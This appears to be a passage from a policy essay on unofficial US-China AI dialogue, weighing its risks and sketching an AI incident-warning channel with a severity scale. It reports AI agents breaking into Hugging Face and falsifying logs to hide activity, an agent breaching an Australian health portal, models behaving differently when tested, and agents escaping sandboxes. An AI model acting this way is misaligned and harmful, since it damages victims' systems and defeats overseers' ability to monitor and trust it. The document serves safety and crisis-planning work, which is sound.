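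Another complaint is that China uses talks to delay. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that thinks drawn-out negotiations help Beijing preserve the status quo. He accepts that both governments may want to talk while doing nothing, perhaps to look responsible or to hold up binding rules. But talks delay policy only if a government waits for them, and the United States plainly did not wait when it announced a major chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. Unofficial talks have even less power to hold up policy, unless officials start postponing decisions because an expert report is unfinished.

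Intelligence collection is a more serious concern, but both sides do it. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, defended the renewed official talks partly because they show Washington where Chinese AI is heading and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The same is true of unofficial talks. Her argument may reassure American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to keep their best engineers at home. Organisers cannot stop participants from reporting what they hear, but they can make sure everyone expects it and prepares accordingly.

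Technical leaks could do harm even if nobody is spying. Guest and colleagues warn that fear of leaks can make institutions unwilling to send people. They recommend rules against sharing technical specifics, careful selection of participants and a focus on concepts. These precautions reduce the danger but also limit what a dialogue can achieve. Besides multi-agent safety, Guest and Williams suggest discussing ways to stop AI systems from seeking excessive influence and ways to detect hazardous behaviour. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said experts could exchange ideas on testing systems that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He also asked how to build "sandboxes", closed test environments, that advanced models cannot escape. Explaining exactly how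 a sandbox works may help others make theirs safer, but it may also help an attacker break out of it.

Participants can also give a false impression of what their governments intend. An American who hears a well-connected Chinese scholar say that Beijing would accept a 24-hour deadline for incident warnings may report this in Washington as the Chinese position, even though no ministry has considered it. Even an honest scholar may not represent wider opinion. At the Brookings event in 2025, Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Xiao Qian then pointed out that Chinese experts were fiercely divided on the question. An American who had met only Lu could have misjudged what China expects. The best protection is to hear from several people and ask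 officials to confirm anything important. Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that nobody feels deceived when an institution acts against the views its employee expressed.

The best-supported objection to unofficial talks is that a government may use them as an excuse to avoid official ones. Chinese participants in the old nuclear dialogue used its success as an argument against official talks, which never became regular during the dialogue's 15 years. Xiao replies that when governments are not ready to discuss a subject directly, scholars should go ahead and prepare for when they are. The AI record gives her some support, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue did not stop the two governments from meeting in Geneva or New York. Conveners can still lower the risk by saying from the start which questions they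 will leave to governments.

### What an incident warning requires

An AI incident warning, of the kind that the planned US-China channel would carry, shows where the work of experts has to end.

Unofficial contacts cannot authenticate a government's message in a crisis. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company breaks into the control system of an American water utility, and Beijing sends a message saying that this is an accident and that engineers are trying to stop it. Washington first has to confirm that the message came from the Chinese government, because a criminal or another AI agent could have sent it to make an attack look harmless. Even the technical records might mislead investigators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. To authenticate messages, governments can exchange codes, name duty officers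 and test the line every week. A professor who rings a friend at the State Department may have accurate information, but the department could treat it only as a rumour.

The Chinese government also needs the facts from the company involved in an incident. The company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, since an admission could lead to lawsuits or punishment. An unofficial dialogue can encourage companies to report incidents voluntarily, but only a government can require them to and penalise those that refuse.

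Then someone has to decide how to respond. American officials might disconnect the utility, accept the Chinese explanation, warn the public or prepare to retaliate. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, the message should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Only people with legal authority can make these decisions and answer for them afterwards. Official approval also matters earlier, when the two sides set up the channel. At the October event, Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, said official dialogue provides a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily.

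Experts can prepare most of what these officials would need during an incident, and they could begin with a severity scale. In the example below, the triggers for levels 2, 3 and 4 follow suggestions that Paul Triolo, Chan and Sisson made to VOA, while level 1 and all the deadlines are invented.

| Level | Example | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes its test environment but stays within the company's network | Discuss at the next regular meeting |
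| 2 | An agent gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country but does no damage | Within 24 hours |
| 3 | An agent shuts down a hospital or causes serious economic harm | Within one hour, followed by updates |
| 4 | An incident affects nuclear command and control | Immediately, to both leaders |

Even a simple scale raises questions that are better settled in advance, such as when the deadline for a warning starts to run. OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have obeyed a rule requiring a warning within 24 hours of the attack. A rule that counted from the company's first reasonable suspicion might have worked. But the experts would then have to define "reasonable suspicion" in both languages, and a company could still delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

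Scenarios can help find such problems. Jacquelyn Schneider designed games for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. A group could use this method to test a severity scale by giving each participant ten invented incidents to classify. If most Americans put an incident at level 3 and most Chinese put it at level 1, the definition needs more work.

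Chan suggested that the two governments start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, including cases that are already public. Experts could practise on the public cases now. For example, VOA reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in Australia. American and Chinese specialists could each write the warning they would have wanted if the portal had been in their own country, then compare the results.

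Officials should see this work before it is finished. Kimmel wants them closer to the margins of Track II dialogues. Observers from the agencies that would run the channel could say early which deadlines they could meet and which details they could never share. Otherwise the experts might spend two years working on a form that nobody in either government has permission to fill in.
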